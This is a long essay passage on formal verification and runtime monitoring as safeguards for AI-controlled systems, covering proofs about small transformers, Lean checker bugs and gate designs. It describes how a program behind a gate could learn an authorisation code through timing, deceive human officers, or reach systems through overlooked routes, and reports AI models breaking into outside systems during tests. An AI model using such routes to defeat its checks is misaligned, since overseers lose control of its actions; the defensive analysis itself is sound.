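The cubic proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Attention produces a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can cause an error, a mixture of them can't either. This leaves about 64³ combinations, and the proof is about four million times shorter than checking every input. The accuracy it proves is about five percentage points below the network's actual accuracy, because it assumes the worst possible order for the numbers and counts some correct answers as errors.

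The sub-cubic proofs cannot check even 64³ combinations, so they bound different parts of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes y, which lies between 0 and 10, and another contributes −y plus something between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. But adding the separate worst cases gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because y is taken to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. The algebraic trick moves the average effect of y from the second part to the first before bounding them, so the two effects cancel and the lower bound is −0.1 again. In the experiment, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

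The researchers could not remove all such losses. The table of numbers that controls attention is the product of several smaller tables, and it follows one simple pattern very closely. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each smaller table with its own simple pattern would save more work, but the proof must then assume that all the small errors combine in the worst way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate.

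The same method could in principle prove a safety property if "gives the right answer" were replaced with "does not output LAUNCH". But the guarantee would have to be almost perfect, because a proof that the network is safe on at least 99.999% of 16,777,216 inputs would still allow up to 167 launches.

Later work applied the idea to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. Its explanation gives shorter proofs and tighter limits than earlier explanations of the same networks, which suggests that the earlier ones were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a layer of ReLU neurons that earlier researchers had described only by listing its outputs for every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends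 using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks, because a false or vague explanation yields a weak limit or a long proof. All three papers focus more on explaining what a network does than on guaranteeing the behavior of networks in use.

### Will proofs scale to large networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs experiment, concluded from it in 2024 that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Its main reason was that it is hard to prove a lack of structure, in this case that the parts of a network have no harmful interactions. ARC's Gabriel Wu wrote an estimate of the same small transformer's accuracy that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. His estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

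Developers can make a network easier to verify by penalising it during training whenever the bounds on its outputs are loose. Ladner and colleagues trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel. With changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%. Ordinary training reaches well over 95% on these photographs, so making a network provable still greatly reduces its accuracy, even for small networks and tiny changes.

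A safety property may also be easier to prove than accuracy. An accuracy proof has to establish which of 64 answers scores highest, often by a narrow margin. A network could be trained to keep its LAUNCH score far below its WAIT score, and quite loose bounds could then be enough for the proof. The length of proofs also matters less than it did in 2024, now that AI agents have written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines. Even the cubic proof, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words instead of 64 numbers, would take only about 10^17 operations, or about an hour on a modern graphics processor.

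But the cubic proof works only because the transformer has one layer and only attention. With more layers, the errors compound, and a proof would need a reason why they cancel, which a faster computer can't provide. If such a reason exists, an AI system might find it where people have failed. ARC hasn't proved its conclusion, which is a judgement based on small experiments and mathematical experience. So far the evidence supports it for large networks trained in the ordinary way, but the evidence is weaker for networks that developers design and train with a proof in mind.

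### Language models and the missing formula

Every proof in this section needs a formula for the safe outputs. If a language model controls a missile through a fixed command, the formula is still one line, and the proof is hard because the network is large. If the model outputs ordinary text, nobody has such a formula, because the danger depends on what the text means and what someone does after reading it.

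A list of forbidden sentences would be exact, but it would miss paraphrases, translations and instructions spread over several harmless-looking answers. It could also forbid too much, since a description of how a poison works may help a doctor as well as a murderer.

One could also have a second network score the text for danger, and prove that the score stays below some limit for every prompt. This is a proper specification, and researchers have proved similar ones for images. In one of the competition's problem sets, a network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimated distance is close to the requested one, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. However, the picture could still be wrong, because such a proof shows only that the two networks agree. Similarly, a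 language model could meet its specification and still produce dangerous text that the second network fails to recognise.

Defining the inputs raises a similar difficulty. The competition includes two small networks that classify sentences, one of which detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains them all. The network should give the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

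Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such numbers and the things they represent. A counterexample in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording of the same question may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and that model is far larger than the networks being verified.

Finally, language models usually pick each word fragment at random, using a formula that in exact arithmetic gives every fragment a probability above zero. Any text up to the maximum length therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the developers exclude unlikely fragments or always take the most likely one. Without such a restriction, nobody can prove that the model never outputs a particular text, only that the probability is below some limit.

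## What can still go wrong once a proof has been checked?

When a proof assistant accepts a proof that a program never outputs LAUNCH, it has confirmed that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. Whether the missile stays in its silo also depends on the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on being correct: the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker and the hardware. Each of these has failed in at least one documented case. If the specification refers to anything outside the computer, such as an enemy attack, its description of the outside world must also be correct.

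### The specification and the moon

On 5 October 1960 the early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not expected. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the station was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They launched no counterattack. According to Smith, a first attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

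Smith concluded that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Designers decide which features of the world a program will represent, then write both the program and its specification in terms of those features. A proof shows that the program meets the specification, but both can leave out the same thing. A specification for Thule might have required an alarm whenever strong echoes came from objects rising over the horizon, and a program that met it would have raised the alarm for the moon. Simulated attacks would probably not have exposed the mistake either, because the people who wrote the simulation would have overlooked the moon too.

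Smith also showed how hard it is to specify a much simpler task. Suppose a program must split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program may answer 1 and 14. If we forbid the factor 1, it may answer −1 and −14. In both cases, the program can be proved to meet its specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness".

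Smith's argument matters most for properties that refer to the outside world, such as "never LAUNCH unless the country is under attack". In another incident he describes, an operator had mounted a training tape simulating a full-scale Soviet attack on a spare computer, which took over when the main one developed a fault. For some tense moments, the simulated attack looked real. A program could have launched that day even if it had been proved to launch only when its data indicated an attack. Smith suggested negotiating treaties to slow weapons systems down, so that people would have time to notice facts such as Khrushchev's presence in New York.

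### Programs and physical computers

In his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea", the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proof alone can never verify what a running program will do. A theorem concerns an abstract machine, whose behaviour follows from its definition. A physical computer's behaviour depends on voltages, heat and manufacturing, so it can output 5 for 2 + 2 even if the abstract machine's definition makes the answer 4. We could add the axiom "this chip adds correctly", but we can find out whether it is true only by examining and testing chips.

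Ten computer scientists responded to Fetzer's article with a joint letter calling it ill-informed and dangerous, and protested that he had caricatured their field. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly, treating proofs about programs as a kind of applied mathematics. A calculation about a bridge also predicts what will happen only if the steel behaves as the equations assume. Fetzer was right about the logic, and he accepted that proofs can establish such conditional conclusions. But since his objection applies to all engineering calculations, it doesn't show that proofs about programs are less useful than the rest. Whether they are depends on how often computers depart from the model.

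A program that has been proved correct can still output a wrong value if the chip running it has a design flaw. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly because a table built into the chip lacked five entries. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Every chip of that design made the same mistake, and an attempt to prove the division circuit correct could have exposed it. Chip makers now verify such circuits with the same methods used to verify programs.

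Other faults affect a single machine. Smith mentions a faulty chip in an American warning system that put random digits into the count of incoming missiles and caused a false alert. In a Belgian election in 2003, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. Changing one bit in memory from 0 to 1 can add exactly that number, 2^12, to a total, and a cosmic ray may have been the cause.

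No proof about software rules out a stored bit changing by accident, but designers can make such a change less likely to matter. If a missile's control program stores WAIT as 0 and LAUNCH as 1, one changed bit is enough to fire the missile. If the two commands are instead 64-bit patterns that differ in 32 places, and the launcher ignores every other pattern, 32 particular bits have to change. The circuit that compares the patterns can still fail, so engineers often duplicate it.

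### Where the proof stops

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of the Lean language, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved." in a talk that March (*Lean*, 2026).

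kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend experiment in testing it anyway. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. It reads a size from the file and requests that much memory, so a 156-byte file that lists a size of several exabytes crashes it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, like the overflow in the 32-bit example, and the program may then write far more than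 23 bytes into the space. Lean proofs about a program assume the runtime is correct. The proofs for the 123 open-source libraries covered the compiled code, so they rely on fewer assumptions.

The compression theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. Taken alone, the theorem would hold even for a program that copied its input without compressing it. Still, the experiment is good evidence for verification, because all the bugs it found were outside what the proofs covered.

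SP1 Hypercube, a system from Succinct Labs, had errors in the part its developers said they had verified. It runs programs written for RISC-V processors and produces a short cryptographic proof that each ran correctly, so others can trust the result without rerunning the program. The record of each instruction must satisfy certain equations. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified the equations for 62 instructions in Lean, against the official description of RISC-V. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

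One of the other 11, JALR, jumps to a new place in the program. It adds two numbers to get an address, then sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, so a sum of 1,001 should lead to address 1,000. SP1 omitted the second step and required the sum itself to be divisible by 4, so it crashed on 1,001. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, which excluded every case where the missing step mattered. According to a comment in the code, nobody had yet proved this assumption. Standard tests for RISC-V processors exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it. The bug could stop a legitimate program from getting its cryptographic proof, but it didn't make SP1 certify a wrong result.

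Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions. Because of a copying error, one theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. No case satisfies that assumption, so the theorem is true whatever the equations are. Other theorems, still unfinished, compared the instructions for loading two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. Three instructions had no theorem at all.

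Contradictory assumptions would also let someone prove that any program, safe or not, never outputs LAUNCH. Developers can guard against this by proving that at least one realistic case satisfies all the assumptions. They also need a proof that covers the whole system. Each of SP1's 51 sound theorems covers only a single instruction, and the argument joining them into a complete run rested on unproved assumptions about memory and the links between parts.

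### Bugs in the proof checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with the help of AI, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Anyone could have used the same trick to obtain a checked proof that an unsafe missile program was safe.

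De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the fault concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler one. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its contents used, the kernel dropped the parameter from the simpler definition before checking it. An expression that broke Lean's rules could therefore pass unnoticed and be used to prove a contradiction. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

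Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug that let through an expression in Kumar's file. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records another kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in Lean's text-handling code to make a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem appear with check marks beside it.

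Paulson (2026) concludes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that kernels should do less. Lean's kernel includes complicated rules for defining types. Isabelle, which Paulson created, derives such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though he thinks it has had far fewer than some other systems. He also doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that the first had missed.

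De Moura's postmortem, two days later, contains some evidence against that doubt. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to find several more errors in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But a second checker protects better against accidents than against deliberate deception, because someone trying to deceive can look for a separate weakness in each checker, as happened with the Collatz file.

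By October Lean came with a checker that had itself been verified. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, so con-leche can never accept a proof of "False". The proof has to assume that a particular set theory is consistent, as Gödel's theorem leads us to expect.

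Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the official kernel had to check the proof about it. To reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed. In December, Breitner reported in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being asked to.

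### Four questions about an AI-written proof

Even a bug-free checker confirms only the theorem it is given. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists questions to ask before believing a claim about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches what people say it means, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The axioms need checking because Lean lets a user declare any statement an axiom, including the one to be proved.

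The first question takes the most human judgement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon find this mistake. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture requires primes p and q with p + q = n. His version in effect requires p + q − n = 0, and in Lean subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy his version for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernels accepted the proof.

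AI systems also make such changes without being asked. Smith's factoring program met its specification with a useless answer, and AI translators can similarly produce a useless specification. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the wrong conclusion became provable. They also cite an agent whose Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

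Even an accurate statement can take a long time to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its very long proof. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code that autumn, he also found about 38 whose code didn't state the main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

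Even for a statement as short as "never outputs LAUNCH", a reader has to check what "outputs" means in the formal model. If the definition covers the screen but omits the cable to the launcher, the theorem may be true even if the program fires the missile.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

If safety depends on events outside the computer, as it did at Thule, a proof needs a mathematical description of those events. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to build such descriptions for advanced AI systems. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three components:

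- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The evidence can be a complete proof, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it is uncertain, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this assurance. They compare AI with bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

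In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also considered the weights of large neural networks far too complicated for proofs. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, largely agreed about the weights in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). But she replied that the proposal doesn't require proofs about them, because the verifier checks the AI system's proposed actions before they take effect. This answers the objection about the weights but not the one about the world model.

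Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that a proof about software doesn't establish what will happen in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

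Ammann argues that a model can be true without being exact, which is a good reply to Dickson's claim that guarantees need complete data about starting conditions. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A proof based on that limit holds for every temperature below it, so nobody has to measure or predict the exact value. But a cautious model can make a system useless. A model of the Thule radar in which echoes could come from anything would have covered the moon, but then no radar signal could have justified an alarm. A narrower model would have needed a list of everything that reflects radar, and the designers' list didn't include the moon.

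The two sides also disagreed about machines that make DNA. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replied that it would be enough to reject any sequence whose proteins could get the virus into a human cell. This test shows that a guarantee needs less than Dickson asked for, but it relies on knowledge of biology that could be incomplete. It would also reject some useful gene therapies and miss a sequence that codes for a poison. Ammann's co-author Steve Omohundro suggested that machines make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that a machine does this requires no model of the body, but people still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to approve.

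Ammann also wanted a monitor to compare the world with the model while the system runs, and to switch to a simpler backup if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Ammann has the better argument on this point, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can show that it is wrong. But the monitor helps only if it detects the difference early enough to switch. After a missile has been launched, for example, it is too late.

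Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann proposed cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that nobody has swapped the software, but people would still have to trust the hardware, as Fetzer had pointed out.

Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for scientifically well-understood areas, such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters describe the method as suited to well-understood areas when arguing that it is feasible, but as necessary for powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

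When Ammann wrote, Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was paying researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. She and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the large software proofs of 2026 confirmed this. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with modelling and specification, which Tolmach and Klaus identified as the bottleneck in September 2026. World models that a system learns itself might reduce that work. In February 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still presented them as a vision for the next generation of AI agents, but cited early work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error.

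## Can the dangerous output be put behind a part small enough to prove?

Engineers often have to use a program that they cannot verify. They usually put a much smaller component, called a gate, between the program and the danger, and verify the gate instead. Every dangerous command must pass through the gate, which can refuse it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also relies on it, since its verifier checks an AI system's actions before they take effect.

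### A gate with an authorisation code

Suppose the launcher accepts commands only from a gate. Someone tosses a coin 128 times and stores the results in the gate as a secret code. The officers who may order a launch keep the only other copy. The complicated program can send the gate messages at any time, each consisting of a command and a 128-bit number. The gate follows one rule:

if command = LAUNCH and number = code, send LAUNCH; otherwise send WAIT

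To order a launch, the officers give the code to the program, which passes it to the gate. They then have to replace the code, because the program could store it and use it again.

The property to prove is that the gate never sends LAUNCH in response to a message with the wrong number. Only the first half of the rule sends LAUNCH, and it applies only if the number equals the code. Neither half changes the stored code, so this remains true after any number of messages. The proof covers every possible sequence of messages, so it holds whether the program behind the gate is a neural network with a trillion parameters or something an enemy wrote. Rice's theorem does not rule out this proof, because the proof concerns one short program that the designers chose.

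The program can still guess the code. If it has no information about the code, each guess has a 2^−128 chance of succeeding. A billion guesses a second for a century would have a total chance of about 10^−20. The program and the gate together do not strictly satisfy "no input ever leads to LAUNCH", because one of the 2^128 possible codes does lead to it. But the designers can make the chance as small as they like, since every extra bit in the code halves it. They could also rule out guessing by having the officers enter the code on a keypad that only the gate can read.

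### Other routes, leaks and deception

The proof covers only the gate, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous launch if the launcher also accepts commands from a maintenance port or a radio link. Designers easily overlook such routes. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left open an internet connection that the models had been told did not exist.

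The code must also stay secret, and the gate can leak it through timing. Suppose the gate compares the two numbers one byte (eight bits) at a time and stops at the first difference. It then takes slightly longer to answer when the first byte is right. A program that can measure the delay needs at most 256 guesses to find the first byte, then 256 for the second, and so on, so it finds all 16 bytes within 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128. The theorem about the gate remains true because it doesn't cover timing. Comparing all 16 bytes every time removes this particular leak.

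Finally, the officers must not be deceived. If they learn about the outside world only from the program's screens, a false picture of an attack, like the one the moon produced at Thule, could persuade them to enter the code, and the gate would correctly forward the order. They need a source of information that doesn't pass through the program. They also need to know what they are authorising, since a program that receives a valid code for one target could send it with a different target.

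### Isolation by a verified kernel

If the gate and the program run on the same computer, the program must not be able to overwrite the gate's memory, send commands directly to the launcher, or take processor time the gate needs. An operating-system kernel can enforce this separation, and a proof about the kernel, such as the one for seL4, is a strong reason to trust the kernel to do so.

The American defence research agency DARPA paid for a demonstration on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Most of its software had no proof, but seL4 kept the parts separate. According to the seL4 website, professional hackers received full access to the software that handled a camera, which ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). They crashed the virtual machine but could not affect the flight. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of adapting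 the helicopter, so the method doesn't require a team of proof experts to rebuild everything.

Cloud companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because customers who don't trust one another share computers. In June 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on every virtual machine that runs on its Graviton5 processors. The engine is a small component that keeps these virtual machines separate from one another and from AWS's staff. Its developers planned for verification from the start, and the announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle.

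However, running the gate on a shared computer enlarges the trusted base, because a gate of a few lines then depends on thousands of lines of kernel code and a complicated processor. Sha suggests building the verified part directly into a programmable chip, where operating system faults cannot reach it. For a single launcher, a separate circuit like this is probably the better choice.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

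A gate is a simple runtime monitor, a component that watches a program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden action. Fred Schneider, who had helped define safety properties in 1985, later studied monitors that can observe a program's steps and stop the program, but have no information about what it would do later or might have done instead. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

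The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to any other. The monitor cannot observe later steps in advance, so it must stop the program as soon as the run breaks the rule, even if those steps would have put things right. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never stop that run. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

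One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory, which it sets when the program reads a file. While the bit is set, the monitor stops the program if it tries to send anything. Schneider points out that this works only if the designers have identified every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system.

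"No LAUNCH without the code" is a rule of this kind, but "the program must not reveal the code" is not. Suppose the program prints a 128-bit number that equals the code. It has revealed the code if it copied it, but has revealed nothing if it would have printed the same number whatever the code was. The two runs look identical, so a monitor that observes only one run cannot distinguish them. It can enforce only a stricter rule, such as blocking all output.

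A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. More powerful monitors, which can hold back a program's actions or insert others, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

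### The Simplex architecture

Stopping the program works for a missile launcher because WAIT is always available. An aeroplane in flight has no such command, so if its program is stopped, something else has to fly it. In the Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller takes over whenever the complicated one is about to do something dangerous.

Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The final list is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

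Sorting is a convenient case because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Often nobody can say whether a steering command is the right one, so the monitor allows any command after which the simple controller could still recover.

A car approaching a wall shows what this involves. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet but certainly will. "The car has not hit the wall" is therefore true but not inductive, like "y ≥ 1" in the example with x and y. If the brakes slow the car at a rate a, a car with speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With d for the distance to the wall, the missing condition is

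v² ≤ 2ad.

Braking preserves this condition, and the condition rules out a collision. For a = 5 metres per second squared and d = 40 metres, the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second. A real monitor has to act a little earlier because the car can speed up between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car must still be able to stop after another tenth of a second at full power. That lowers the limit at 40 metres to about 19.2 metres per second.

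The proof involves the brakes, the engine's power and the monitor, but not the driver. Hobbs and colleagues note that it therefore gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complicated, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. If the safe region is too complicated to calculate in advance, the monitor can simulate the emergency manoeuvre from the current position and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during the run can even replace the proof of the backup controller. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 fighter aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

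Real F-16s carry a system of this type in which the unverified controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers, a sophisticated one and a simpler one derived from the older 747. Sha recommends that the sophisticated controller keep the aeroplane within the conditions the simpler one can handle.

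These guarantees depend on the model of the vehicle. If ice reduces the braking rate from 5 to 1 metre per second squared, a car at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop instead of 40, and a monitor that relies on the old figure will brake far too late. The guarantees also depend on what the sensors report. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend Simplex for vehicles controlled by large neural networks, because full verification of such networks is not yet feasible. But they warn that if the vision system misses a pedestrian, all the later reasoning can be correct for a scene without the pedestrian.

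### Always and never

A gate that blocked every command would be safe but useless. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls this the "Always/Never" problem and explains that any part added to prevent an accident is one more part that can fail when the weapon is supposed to work. The US Army resisted a safety device for this reason in the late 1950s.

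The same conflict arises with gates. Suppose a gate wrongly passes one forbidden command in a thousand and wrongly blocks one authorised command in a thousand. If two such gates must approve each command and their errors are independent, only one forbidden command in a million gets through, but the pair blocks about two authorised commands in a thousand. With three gates, where a command needs approval from any two, both error rates fall to about three in a million. These figures don't hold if one cause, such as a fire, can disable several gates at once, or if the part that counts the votes is faulty.

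In 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, set numerical limits on the chance that faulty components would set off a US weapon before it received its arming signal. The limit was one in 10^9 over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in 10^6 for each occurrence of an accident or other abnormal conditions. The department's handbook still gives both figures.

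The record of past accidents could not show that weapons met these limits. Even if each accident had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would be about a 74% chance that 30 accidents caused none. Engineers at Sandia therefore turned to designs whose behaviour in an accident they could understand. The published principles are to isolate the critical parts from outside energy, accept only signals that an accident could not plausibly produce, and ensure that a badly damaged weapon becomes inoperable. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* attributes the success of this approach to simple mechanical systems, and notes that the designers avoided software.

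Walske's numbers cover faulty components, not people. A separate standard in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) requires measures to prevent deliberate launches that a competent authority has not ordered, but it sets no probability. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* describes technical barriers called Permissive Action Links, which stop an unauthorised person who has got hold of a weapon from using it. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. NTI's *A Perfect Record* cautions that risk assessments may not take enough account of human error and judgement.

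### Dangers that a gate cannot recognise

A gate can block LAUNCH because LAUNCH is one exact value that has to pass through one place. Suppose the program can also send messages to the officers who hold the code. A message that persuades them to launch is as dangerous as the command, but a few lines of code cannot distinguish it from an accurate warning in the same words. To filter such messages, a gate would need extensive knowledge of the world and of the officers, and it would probably be as hard to verify as the program behind it.

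A different difficulty arises when the program's output is itself software, which could work properly on another machine for a year and then do something harmful. A gate that only monitors behaviour would let this software through, because nothing bad has happened yet. If the gate analyses the software instead, Rice's theorem applies again, unless the software has to come with its own proof. Schneider mentions this method, called proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. It works only if someone can state what the software must never do. Otherwise, the designers can put another gate wherever the software could cause harm, provided they can find all those places.

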